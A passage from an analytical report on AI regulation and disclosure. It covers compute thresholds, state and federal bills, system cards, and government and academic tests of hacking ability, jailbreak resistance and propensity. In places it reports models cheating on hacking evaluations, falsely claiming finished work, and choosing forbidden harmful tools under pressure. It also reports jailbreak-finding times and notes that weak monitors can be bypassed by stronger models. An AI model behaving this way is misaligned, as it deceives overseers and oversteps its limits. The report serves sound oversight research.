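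Compute is a practical measure for lawmakers because developers can estimate it before training starts, unlike a benchmark score, and regulators can check the estimate against hardware records. It is also a fairly good indicator of which new models are the most capable, since training them still takes enormous amounts of compute.

A common approximation is C ≈ 6 × P × T, where C is training compute, P is the number of parameters and T is the number of tokens in the training text. Training a model with 30 billion parameters on 40 trillion tokens takes about 7.2 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below both the European and the American thresholds. The formula doesn't account for the quality of the data or the training method.

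Better methods therefore weaken a fixed compute threshold. Suppose the compute needed for a given ability falls to a third of its previous level each year. An ability that takes 2 × 10²⁶ operations in 2026 would take about 7 × 10²⁵ in 2027. From then on, a new developer could reach it without having to report to New York, which is an example of the access effect that Pilz and colleagues describe. The compute needed would stay above the European threshold until 2029.

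A model can often solve harder problems if it generates a long chain of intermediate steps or tries several answers before choosing one. The training that teaches it to do this counts toward the compute threshold, but the computing it uses for each answer does not. A user with a large budget can therefore get more ability from the model without changing its legal status.

Distillation, in which developers train a small model on the outputs of a larger one, can give the small model abilities that were expensive to develop. The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in 2025 addressed this with a second category of frontier model, for those distilled from another frontier model at a computing cost of more than $5 million (Hunton, *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, 2025). The final law dropped this category because lawmakers adopted California's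 definition of a covered model instead (MultiState, *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*).

Congress has discussed distillation mainly as theft. Nextgov's *Tech Bills of the Week* (2026) describes a Senate bill to penalise Chinese companies that train their models on American ones. Penalties might deter some copying, but they wouldn't provide any information about what the copied models can do.

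### A small, capable model under these laws

Three hypothetical models each have 30 billion parameters, cost little to run, and find software flaws about as well as the previous year's best models. They differ only in how their developers made them.

| How the developer made the model | Training compute | US state laws | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch, on ordinary text | 7.2 × 10²⁴ | No duties | Basic duties |
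| From scratch, partly on 2 trillion tokens written by a larger model | 7.2 × 10²⁴, or 1.1 × 10²⁵ including the writing | No duties | Systemic-risk duties, unless the developer rebuts the presumption |
| By cutting down its own larger model, which took 2 × 10²⁶ | More than 2 × 10²⁶ | Probably a transparency report | Systemic-risk duties, unless the developer rebuts the presumption |

The second model crosses the European threshold because the Act counts the compute used to generate training data. Generating text takes about two operations per parameter for each token, so a larger model with a trillion parameters uses about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to generate 2 trillion tokens. New York's definition mentions only training and later modifications, but the total would be far below 10²⁶ operations even if the state counted generating the data.

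In the three states, none of the duties in the New York table apply to the first two models. The ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk does not apply to them either, because it covers only frontier models. This is true even if the models have 100 million users or the developer earns billions of dollars. A large company would still need a framework for its frontier models, but the framework would not have to cover these two.

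The third model probably counts in New York because the state's definition includes material changes to an earlier model. Buyers could therefore find a report for one of these models and none for another that is equally dangerous. The laws' requirements also don't depend on a model's price or how heavily it is used. If the efficient model in the earlier hypothetical example were small enough, the states would not require any document from its developer.

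SB 53 partly addresses this problem. By 1 January 2027, and every year after, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and its developers. Starting in 2028, New York's new AI office must also use its annual reports to recommend any updates it thinks necessary, and it may consider requiring more disclosure through regulations. These reviews can fix an outdated number, but lawmakers would probably have to add a trigger based on ability or use to cover the first two models.

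### Trust, verification and the proposals in Congress

A Carnegie Endowment report, *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), is broadly favourable towards SB 53. It argues that governments could entrench bad rules if they act too early, but could leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. A disclosure law, it argues, produces evidence for later decisions while leaving the technical choices to the companies that know most about them. The report still calls SB 53 only a first step. It recommends that California strengthen outside evaluation, make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for the possibility that AI fully automates AI research.

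The report also treats which companies the law should cover as an open design choice. Its assessment is informed but not independent, because its lead writer and another contributor worked on the California report that first proposed this approach. Members of its writing and advisory groups have since moved to Anthropic and OpenAI.

The sponsors of a bill in Congress are less willing to rely on companies. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), a statement from her office, Congresswoman Sara Jacobs complains that "the companies write their own rules" while their models break out of test environments. This is a fair criticism of the state laws, which still let the developer choose the thresholds. Carnegie would presumably reply that regulators don't yet know enough to choose better ones.

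*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 4 December 2026) compares three federal proposals. Under each, a new regulator in the Commerce Department would set up a system for evaluating advanced AI, and the government could block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

- The SAFE AI Act, the only one with sponsors from both parties, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. They would test models against government standards before release or internal use.
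- The MONITOR Act would require a licence before a developer could release an advanced model, with independent organisations doing the verification.
- The FRONTIER Act, as revised, would also rely on independent organisations but would set no binding federal safety standards.

These proposals address both questions in the GPT-4.1 dispute. They treat greater capability as a reason for more disclosure, outside testing and possible refusal. The SAFE AI Act would let the government limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the three but criticise its timetable, because most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months.

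*Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) describes a fourth proposal, the AI Kill Switch Act, which would cover a system only if it cost over $100 million to train at US cloud prices and earned its operator at least $500 million in the previous year. Revenue from the system itself is a closer measure of exposure than the company's total revenue. But the bill would not cover a model that was cheap to train, however many people use it, or an unreleased model, which earns no revenue. As computing gets cheaper, the $100 million threshold would also exempt larger training runs.

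Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill. According to Politico, as relayed by Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), it would require independent evaluators to assess developers and their models periodically. Evaluators who found an imminent danger of a kind listed in the bill would have to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours of finishing the assessment. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The draft would also override some state laws.

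The damage figures in Anthropic's draft match those in the state laws, but New York uses them to define what a large developer must assess and report, while the draft would use them to limit when the government may intervene. The risk would also have to be imminent. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that this could make a dangerous release harder to stop than it is now. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Anthropic responded to such criticism by promising to revise the draft.

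Amodei's outline of 30 November is closer to the three congressional bills. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, its proposals include risk assessments before training or internal use, independent tests, and government authority to block unsafe models.

None of these proposals is law. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, but AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) predicts that the proposals will be hard to pass, partly because President Trump opposes measures that could hinder the industry. His administration relies on a voluntary accord that he signed with leading AI companies in September, which includes internal and external safety audits. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire their external auditors. If companies comply,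 these audits will begin at least a year before the ones Illinois requires. But because the accord is voluntary, it does not compel developers to publish unfavourable findings.

### China's rules on public services

China's AI Safety Governance Framework, which a national standards committee revised in 2025, recommends grading risks by a system's level of intelligence, where people use it and on what scale. It combines capability and exposure more directly than the American laws do, but it is voluntary, so no capability level triggers a mandatory duty.

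China's binding rules instead depend on whether a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people. Since 2023, a company offering such a generative AI service to the Chinese public has had to complete a security assessment and register its algorithm. This rule can cover a modest chatbot while excluding a far more capable model used only inside a company. The company reports to officials, so the rule doesn't guarantee the public a system card.

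China may add a rule based on capability. Transformer's *Kimi K3 is no reason for China panic* cites a Reuters report that the government was considering restrictions on models with advanced abilities, possibly including limits on open-weight releases. Such limits would make permission to release a model depend on what it can do, but they might not require its developer to publish anything about it.

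## What developers have published

In 2025 and 2026, more capable models did not consistently come with fuller system cards. Anthropic and OpenAI wrote long cards for very capable models, but xAI and several Chinese companies published little or nothing about severe risks for their flagships. OpenAI also released GPT-5.4 Pro without its own card, although some critics considered it the strongest model available for many risky tasks.

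### Eight flagship models of 2025

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, compared what eight companies had published about their flagship models. The comparison covered four severe risks: biological and chemical weapons, hacking, automated AI research, and scheming or other misaligned behaviour. The institute gave page references, so each model card has at least as many pages as the highest page number cited from it.

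| Model | Developer | Severe risks covered, out of four | Length of card, at least | Outside testers listed for these risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Anthropic | 4 | 148 pages | UK AI Security Institute, Apollo Research |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 4 | 43 pages | SecureBio, Pattern Labs |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google DeepMind | 4 | 20 pages, plus a technical report | None |
| Grok 4 | xAI | 3 | 6 pages | None |
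| Llama 4 | Meta | 2, with few details | No page references | None |
| R1 | DeepSeek | 0 | No page references | None |
| GLM-4.6 | Z.ai | 0 | No page references | None |
| Qwen3-Max | Alibaba | 0 | No page references | None |

The companies also differed in timing. OpenAI published the *GPT-5 System Card* on 7 August 2025, the day it released the model. xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July, but the file containing its card is dated 20 August, six weeks later.

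These eight cases refute a strict rule that every company's best model gets a full card. They can't show whether capability or company policy causes the differences, because each developer appears only once. Adding an exact capability score to every row wouldn't solve this. With eight models, even a rank correlation of 0.7 between capability and card length would not be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The table also omits weaker models, which would have less detailed documents if developers scaled disclosure with capability.

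Some of the zeros might be excusable because the models were less capable. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* argues that DeepSeek should have tested a later model, V3.2, even though it probably wasn't capable enough to be dangerous. Developers need tests to find out when a model becomes capable enough to be dangerous, and for open-weight models they need to find out before release. The article gives the example of Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator. People discovered only after its release that it could produce sexual images of children, and it kept circulating after it was eventually withdrawn.

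### Why page counts mislead

According to page counts that circulated in July 2026, the Claude Fable 5 card has 319 pages, the GPT-5.6 card has 77 and the Gemini 3 card has 26. Even if those counts are right, the longest card doesn't necessarily contain 12 times as much information as the shortest.

Companies divide their material differently, which makes their disclosures harder to compare. Google DeepMind put some of its hacking and AI research results for Gemini 2.5 Pro in a separate technical report, and the methods for its scheming tests in a research paper. The documentation for its later Gemini 4 Argon is 14 pages long, or 231 with the separate safety report.

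A card may also be long because of a single topic. By the Future of Life Institute's page references, the Claude Sonnet 4.5 card has about 104 pages on the four severe risks, and the GPT-5 card has about 29. Misalignment takes up 65 of Anthropic's pages and six of OpenAI's, which accounts for almost four-fifths of the difference. On automated AI research, Anthropic has 12 pages and OpenAI has nine. Anthropic told readers much more about how its model might misbehave, but the page totals exaggerate the gap on the other three risks.

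Some published test results give readers little information. The GPT-5 card includes a table of results from OpenAI's standard test of refusing harmful requests, but OpenAI wrote that recent models score so close to perfect that the test "no longer provides a useful signal" of small changes. A sentence confirming which version of a model was tested can be more useful than such a table. The Future of Life Institute recorded that the final safety tests for Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Grok 4 used the same version of the model that the company released. Without that confirmation, readers don't know whether the results describe the product they are using.

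A list of outside testers is also weak evidence that testing was thorough. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* argues that outside testing achieves little if the testers can't verify that a model is safe and the company doesn't have to listen to them. This matters because most public data on model safety come from developers' own tests, as iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* points out. A useful card would explain what access the testers had, what they concluded, and what the company did in response.

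### GPT-5.4 Pro, the strongest version without a card

OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Pro on 5 March 2026, with a system card that covered only Thinking. OpenAI marketed Pro to people who wanted maximum performance on complex tasks. It published some of Pro's scores on capability benchmarks but no safety results for Pro.

Two independent researchers argued that Pro was probably the best model at many tasks that matter for catastrophic risk, including biological research, hacking operations and computer use. They inferred this from general benchmarks, so they could have been wrong about particular dangerous tasks. They were less confident that Pro was the best coding agent. On one hard science test, the top two scores were nearly tied, at 94.4% and 94.3%.

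The researchers noticed the problem by accident. One of them spent $6,000 running a biology benchmark on the earlier GPT-5.2 Pro when he had meant to use GPT-5.2 Thinking. The score was surprisingly high: on questions about scientific figures, GPT-5.2 Pro without tools did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 with them. The researchers wanted to check the result against OpenAI's own, but OpenAI hadn't published any safety-relevant results for GPT-5.2 Pro either. Their best guess was that for about two months, until Opus 4.6 came out, GPT-5.2 Pro had been the leading model for some biology tasks with both peaceful and harmful uses.

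The researchers thought it highly unlikely that GPT-5.4 Pro posed a catastrophic risk, largely because OpenAI's safeguards, such as its filters for questions about weapons, also covered Pro. They were concerned about early warning, because if Pro turned out to be much better at hacking or biology than other models, people outside OpenAI would want to revise their estimates of when serious danger might arrive.

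OpenAI had explained its reasoning for earlier models. In the o3-pro announcement, it referred readers to the o3 card because o3-pro used the same underlying model as o3. In the GPT-5 card, OpenAI described the Pro version as the thinking model with "parallel test time compute", meaning that it uses more computation for each answer by pursuing several lines of reasoning at once. OpenAI called the thinking model's safety results "strong proxies" for Pro's and did not rerun those tests on Pro.

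This argument has some force because Pro has the same parameters as the thinking model, and so the same knowledge and refusal training. Anyone can also build a rough imitation of Pro by asking the thinking model a question many times and having another model choose the best answer. If the thinking model is safe even when used this way, Pro should add little danger. But OpenAI would need to test the thinking model inside such a system to establish that, because tests of single answers aren't enough.

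In OpenAI's jailbreak test, GPT-5's thinking model gave an unsafe answer to 0.5% of prompts about non-violent crime. If GPT-5 Pro made eight independent attempts at each answer, the chance that at least one was unsafe would be 1 − 0.995⁸, or about 4%. In practice, attempts at the same prompt tend to fail together, so the true figure would probably be lower. Whether users see an unsafe attempt depends on how the system chooses among them. Pro could be safer than the thinking model if the system favours cautious answers, or less safe if it favours complete ones.

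The proxy argument is weaker for hazardous capabilities, since the extra computing is meant to solve harder problems. OpenAI accepted this in part. It ran its biology tests on GPT-5's Pro version, on the grounds that more computing can raise some scores and that the thinking model was already near the High threshold. Retesting is sensible where the result could affect a decision. For GPT-5.4 Pro, however, outsiders could not tell whether OpenAI had retested the model and withheld the results or had decided that no retest was necessary.

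Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, had objected to the missing o3-pro card on similar grounds. He argued that the term "system card" exists because the model isn't the only thing that matters. If OpenAI had skipped a full assessment because it expected similar results and had other launches to prepare, he thought it should have said so. The blogger thezvi wanted o3-pro's results added to the existing charts, since they would presumably differ. Both requests would have taken OpenAI much less work than writing a new card. A paragraph explaining which tests it had repeated and why it had left out the others would have met most of Brundage's objection.

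### The count of 857 Chinese releases

The research firm SemiAnalysis has done the largest count of safety disclosures. According to The Indian Express, it reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. The companies were Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax and StepFun. Only 31 of the models, or 3.6%, had a published safety result specific to that model, and nine had one by launch. SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure of any kind for 813 models.

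SemiAnalysis counted a result as a disclosure only if it concerned a named model and covered a topic such as harmful output, jailbreaks, toxicity, privacy, refusals or dangerous capabilities. Arab 48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026) adds that SemiAnalysis accepted either a number or a substantive conclusion, and searched model cards, release notes and technical reports. General statements that a company had tested a model or trained it to be safe did not count. DeepSeek, for example, has a public document saying that it runs safety evaluations and simulated attacks, but the document gives no results for any particular model.

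The definition is good, but the percentage is easy to misread. SemiAnalysis did not apply a flagship model's results to its other sizes and versions, so a company that published thorough tests of one model and released nine smaller versions without separate results would score 10%. The total includes 116 research models and 741 intended for products. Companies name and divide their releases differently, so SemiAnalysis warned against using the percentages to rank them on safety. It also stressed that the lack of a published result does not prove that a company did no tests.

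There is no comparable figure for American companies. Under the same rules, o3-pro and GPT-5.4 Pro would count against OpenAI, despite the long cards for the models they are based on. The American figure would probably still be higher, given how many cards OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published, but the size of the gap is unknown.

No major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with public tests of dangerous capabilities covering hacking, biology and loss of control. Each of the three leading American developers in the table above had done so in 2025, if tests for scheming count as tests for loss of control. This narrower finding is more useful because it doesn't depend on how companies count their versions.

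### Two indices of company practice

Two research projects grade companies more broadly. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on what they disclose about a flagship model. The average score was 40 out of 100. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney scored 14 each. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were in the middle.

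The index covers 15 areas, including how a company acquired its training data, who has access to its model, and how it monitors the model after launch. Seven companies submitted reports on their own models, according to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers*. The researchers wrote the reports for the other six, including Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI.

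The average had been 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023. Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) rightly cautions against reading too much into the fall to 40. The researchers added new indicators and included Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. Newcomers with low scores would pull the average down even if every other company disclosed as much as before.

IBM's result fits poorly with the idea that capability drives disclosure. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* scored IBM far higher for Granite 3.3, a family of small models for businesses, than OpenAI for o3 or Anthropic for Claude 4. This may have more to do with IBM's customers than with its technology. The index reports that companies selling to other businesses were considerably more transparent than the rest, and that they earned about five times as many points on training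 data, computing and other aspects of building the model.

But most of this index concerns other matters, so a company can score high without having tested its model for severe risks. IBM could do very well without publishing any hacking results. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is closer in subject to a system card. It grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using public evidence up to 3 June 2026 and a survey that five of the companies answered. Seven experts graded each area from A to F, choosing their own weights for the indicators. The institute then averaged their grades, counting an A as 4 and an F as 0.

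| Company | Overall grade | Score | Risk assessment | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | B+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C+ | B- |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | F | D |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D- | D |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | D- |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | D- |

The most relevant column, risk assessment, covers tests of dangerous capabilities, how hard testers tried to bring out those capabilities, trials with people, outside review and rewards for finding flaws. The three leading companies have the same grade, although their cards differ greatly in length.

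The information-sharing grade is harder to interpret. Its ten indicators include whether a company answered the institute's survey and whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement on superintelligence, so a company can lose marks for ignoring the survey or disagreeing with the statement. The experts' individual grades are confidential, so readers can't tell how much the experts disagreed.

### Capability or the company?

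Anthropic and OpenAI build some of the most capable models and also lead the safety index, which may suggest that capability drives disclosure. The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China* relays the observation that these two companies lead on both capability and safety, and that most of the gap between American and Chinese companies disappears without them. That observation is about model safety rather than disclosure, but the same problem applies to both, because two companies that are unusual in several ways can produce a strong correlation on their own. They may publish more because their models are dangerous, because they can afford large safety teams, or because their founders care about the subject.

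OpenAI's safety disclosures do not follow model capability very closely. OpenAI published a full system card for GPT-4.5, although it said this was not a frontier model, and no card for GPT-4.1. It also published no safety tests for GPT-5.4 Pro, the strongest version of its generation. The GPT-5 card follows capability more closely, since it concentrates on the main models and puts most results for the smaller ones in an appendix. OpenAI seems to put the most effort into documenting a major new model, and much less into documenting cheaper or more powerful versions of it.

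Meta rose from sixth place to fourth in the safety index between December 2025 and July 2026, while xAI fell from fourth to seventh. xAI's models did not become less capable in those months. The index's reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, and the company's dangerous-capability tests had no results on automated AI research.

Which company developed a model therefore explains differences in disclosure better than the model's capability does. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* similarly concludes that transparency depends mainly on how much each company chooses to prioritise it, and little on industry-wide incentives. Nationality explains the differences poorly, since the three companies with failing grades in the safety index are American, Chinese and French. Capability probably matters more within a company whose safety framework ties tests to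 thresholds. A company's identity also combines causes that nobody has separated, such as customers, money, law and conviction. Companies that signed the EU's code of practice scored slightly higher on the transparency index, but this may be because careful companies were more willing to sign.

### Whether publication changed anything

In the GPT-5 card, OpenAI reported that gpt-5-main, the faster of its two main models, had become worse at following a business's instructions when they conflicted with a user's, and promised a fix. It also promised improvements after finding that the model did worse than GPT-4o on threatening hate speech and exploitative sexual content. This is close to evidence that publication can lead to a correction, but OpenAI knew about the faults before it published them, so even a prompt fix wouldn't prove that publication caused it. Because the promises are public,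 outsiders can check the next card to see whether OpenAI kept them.

The same card contains good evidence that testing leads developers to improve their models, although a company could do the same testing and training without telling anyone. OpenAI had seen earlier reasoning models claim to have finished work they hadn't done, so it gave GPT-5 impossible tasks during training and rewarded it for admitting failure. Deceptive answers on OpenAI's coding test fell from 47% for o3 to 17% for GPT-5.

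In a clearer case, a published statement led critics to correct their own mistake. When the two researchers first wrote about GPT-5.4 Pro, they treated the missing safety tests as a recent problem that nobody had noticed. A reader pointed them to OpenAI's statement that the o3 card also covered o3-pro, and in their reply the researchers quoted the passage about proxies from the GPT-5 card. They then corrected their article to say that the practice went back at least to o3-pro and that Pro was probably the Thinking model with extra computing power. They kept their recommendation that a small outside team should quickly test powerful new releases.

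Companies have also disclosed more when outsiders asked them to. In the 2024 round of the transparency index, companies that submitted reports made information public for the first time on an average of 16.6 of the 100 indicators. This is the best measured effect of outside scrutiny on disclosure, but it does not show that safety improved.

In 2026, the US government also intervened in the release of new models. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #77* that OpenAI first limited GPT-5.6 to trusted partners at the government's request, to allow time to assess its capabilities before the public launch on 9 July. A system card published on launch day could not have provided that time. The government had earlier told Anthropic to restrict access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because of national security concerns about their hacking abilities.

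## Tests that compare models of different capability

A system card mostly compares a model with its developer's older models, on tests the developer chose. Finding out whether risk rises with capability requires running the same tests on models from several developers. Government testers and academics have done this for three things that affect expected harm: hazardous capability, safeguard strength, and propensity. Hazardous capability has risen steeply from one generation of models to the next. Safeguard strength is only weakly related to capability, and the results for propensity are mixed.

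### Hacking ability

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has been testing models since November 2023. For hacking, it uses METR's time-horizon method and bases task lengths on experts' estimates. The length of task that models complete half the time grew from under ten minutes in early 2023 to over an hour by mid-2025, doubling about every eight months or faster.

The pace then picked up. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of tasks models can handle had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. That figure uses a stricter standard of 80% success, but AISI's estimate three months earlier was eight months by either standard. Over a year, doubling every eight months makes the tasks about 2.8 times as long, while doubling every 4.7 months makes them about 5.9 times as long.

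Hacking ability has grown at about the same rate as general ability. AISI calculates from METR's results that the length of ordinary software tasks models can complete has doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024. Similar rates are what one would expect if hacking mostly draws on the same skills as programming, in which case a developer can't easily improve one without the other.

These growth rates depend partly on the token limit used in testing. AISI's February estimate allowed each model 2.5 million tokens per task, and AISI has since found that raising such limits changes both the measured ability of the leading models and how fast they appear to improve. AISI's trend charts cover only the leading models and plot the best result so far, so the lines can't fall. AISI also found models cheating in all of its hacking evaluations, which can inflate scores unless the testers notice.

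The change on the hardest tasks is too large for these problems to explain. No model could complete any of AISI's expert-level hacking exercises before April 2025. AISI reports that about a year later, Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with restricted access, succeeded 73% of the time.

Such exercises test one skill at a time, so AISI also builds "ranges", mock company networks in which a model must carry out a whole attack without help. One range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and represents a small, weakly defended network that the attacker has already entered. A newer one, Zero Energy, has much stronger defences and no route that the designers deliberately left open.

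| Range | Model | Attacks completed |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11, plus one run cut short by a technical fault |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

The difference between the first two rows could easily be luck, since each model had only ten attempts. A small improvement could also produce it. If the 32 steps were independent and equally hard, GPT-5.5's success rate per step would be about 96.3% and Mythos Preview's about 98.4%, so a gain of about two percentage points per step would double the number of completed attacks.

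The Zero Energy results are much less likely to be due to luck. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI spent five months building the range and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. Two models solved it in every completed run, while their predecessor failed every time. Since specialists misjudged a test they had designed themselves, a developer's forecast that its next model will stay below a threshold also deserves some scepticism.

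Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists the main caveats. AISI disabled the models' safeguards. The network had automated defences but no security staff, and lacked the cloud services most organisations use. AISI also turned off one of Windows' built-in protections because it worked badly with the test equipment.

According to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, a setup error also gave the models access to internal systems at the start, though no login credentials. This weakens the claim that they can break into a hardened network from outside. The error matters less for the comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol, provided that model had the same initial access.

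Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which helped review the network's design, warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation. But he also said the mock network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both solved this range every time, but the median cost of a successful run fell from $429 with the older model to $168 with the newer one, and the median time fell from 42.6 hours to 15.4. A disclosure rule based on whether a model can complete the attack would not distinguish between them, even though the same money would buy about two and a half times as many attacks with GPT-6.2 Astra.

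The outside security company Irregular tested a broader set of problems than AISI did and found a smaller jump. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, based on work with OpenAI, reports that the model solved 86 of 226 hacking challenges (38%), compared with 34 (15%) for GPT-5.6 Sol. This result is probably a better guide to the typical improvement than Zero Energy, where a model gets no credit for an almost complete attack.

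Other hazardous capabilities have risen too. On AISI's open-ended biology questions, the leading models scored 40% below a baseline set by people with PhDs in 2022 and 60% above it in 2025. On 11 simplified tasks related to self-replication, in which an AI system copies itself to other computers, the best success rate rose from under 5% in early 2023 to over 60% in the summer of 2025. The models were better at the early stages, such as obtaining money and computing power, than at the later ones. Scores like these don't show how much a model would help a person in a laboratory, because measuring that requires trials with people.

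### Resistance to misuse

AISI found little sign that more capable models resist misuse better, though they might be expected to, since they should be better at recognising harmful requests. It compared models' scores on GPQA, a benchmark of hard science questions, with how often attacks from a public competition succeeded against them. The attacks covered several kinds of malicious request. The relationship had an R² of 0.097.

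An R² of 0.097 means that a straight-line relationship with capability, as measured by GPQA scores, accounts for about a tenth of the variation in resistance between models.

Suppose the models' attack success rates typically differ from the average by 10 percentage points. With an R² of 0.097, predictions based on GPQA scores would still typically be off by about 9.5 points, or 10 × √(1 − 0.097). R² also has no sign, so R² alone doesn't indicate whether the more capable models were slightly harder or easier to attack.

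A second comparison appears to point the other way. AISI measured how long its experts needed to find a universal jailbreak, one that works across a wide range of harmful requests, in two leading systems released six months apart. In tests using requests related to biological weapons, the experts needed 10 minutes for the earlier system and more than seven hours for the later one, about 40 times as long.

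AISI attributes progress in this area to extra layers of protection at several companies, including new safety training, real-time monitoring of conversations, and more effort to find and fix jailbreaks. The progress should therefore not be credited to the newer model's capability. A company has to pay for each of these protections and decide which models get them.

The best evidence that investment in safeguards matters more than capability comes from comparisons within a single model. AISI found that jailbreaking a model could take many hours for requests about biological weapons and much less time for other harmful requests. Capability can't explain the difference, because the model is the same. Companies have concentrated their safeguards on biological weapons, and some protections, such as separate monitoring models, may cover only that subject. Subjects with fewer legitimate uses are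 also easier to block without annoying honest customers.

Recent models from different companies also varied widely in how hard they were to jailbreak. Simple, publicly available jailbreaks worked on some, while others required many hours of specialist work. AISI says the difference usually comes from how much effort and money the company put into its defences.

Upgrading to a more capable model can make a system easier to misuse, even if the new model refuses harmful requests as often as the old one. If a company keeps an older, weaker model to monitor the new one, users may be able to communicate with the new model in ways the monitor can't interpret.

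A 40-fold increase in effort doesn't mean that harm falls by the same factor, because AISI's attacks worked about equally well on both systems once the experts had found them, and one person can share a jailbreak with thousands. The extra effort mainly deters people who lack the skill or patience to find a jailbreak themselves, and AISI expects a novice to need far longer than its experts did.

The expert time needed to defeat a model's safeguards also changes as attack methods improve. In February 2026, AISI described an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Safeguards that took a person seven hours to defeat in 2025 may offer less protection once such tools become common.

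Later results don't show that more capable models have stronger safeguards. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI needed six hours to develop a jailbreak for GPT-5.5, then among the strongest models at hacking, that worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI provided. OpenAI updated its safeguards in response, but a configuration problem kept AISI from verifying the final version. Six hours is close to the seven for the biology test, but the tests cover different subjects, so the two figures don't establish a trend.

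Safeguards on open-weight models are easy to remove regardless of how capable the model is, and these models are catching up with the leading closed models at hacking. AISI found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro were about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a lag of six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI cautions that the shorter lag doesn't predict whether open models will match the more recent jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

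Developers can leave dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns the hazardous skill, and this safeguard might survive an open release. In October 2026, AISI found that it worked for protein models but might not last if users train the model further.

### Willingness to cause harm

Propensity is harder to test than ability because a model that does no harm may be unwilling or just incapable. *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) addressed this by giving every model the same simulated powers. In each scenario, an agent could complete its task with either a safe tool or a harmful one. The instructions warned the agent not to use the harmful tool and explained the consequences.

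The safe tool then kept returning errors while the researchers increased the pressure on the agent to finish. They used six kinds of pressure, including deadlines, financial losses, and threats to the agent's survival. Combining 979 scenarios with each kind of pressure gave 5,874 tests on hacking, biological and chemical weapons, and self-replication.

The models varied widely in how often they chose the harmful tool. OpenAI's o3 chose it least often, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro chose it in 79% of tests under pressure. Sehwag and colleagues conclude that general capability is "largely decoupled" from propensity, so capability is a weak predictor of how a model will behave.

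The researchers also found that some good behaviour was superficial. When they gave the harmful tools innocent names but left the descriptions and warnings unchanged, o4-mini's rate of harmful choices rose from 15.8% to 59.3%. A safety score can therefore depend on a test detail unrelated to the harm. The scenarios are also artificial, since a deployed agent could usually stop and ask for help when a tool fails. The results are best read as a ranking of models under stress, not as an estimate of how often a model misbehaves in normal use.

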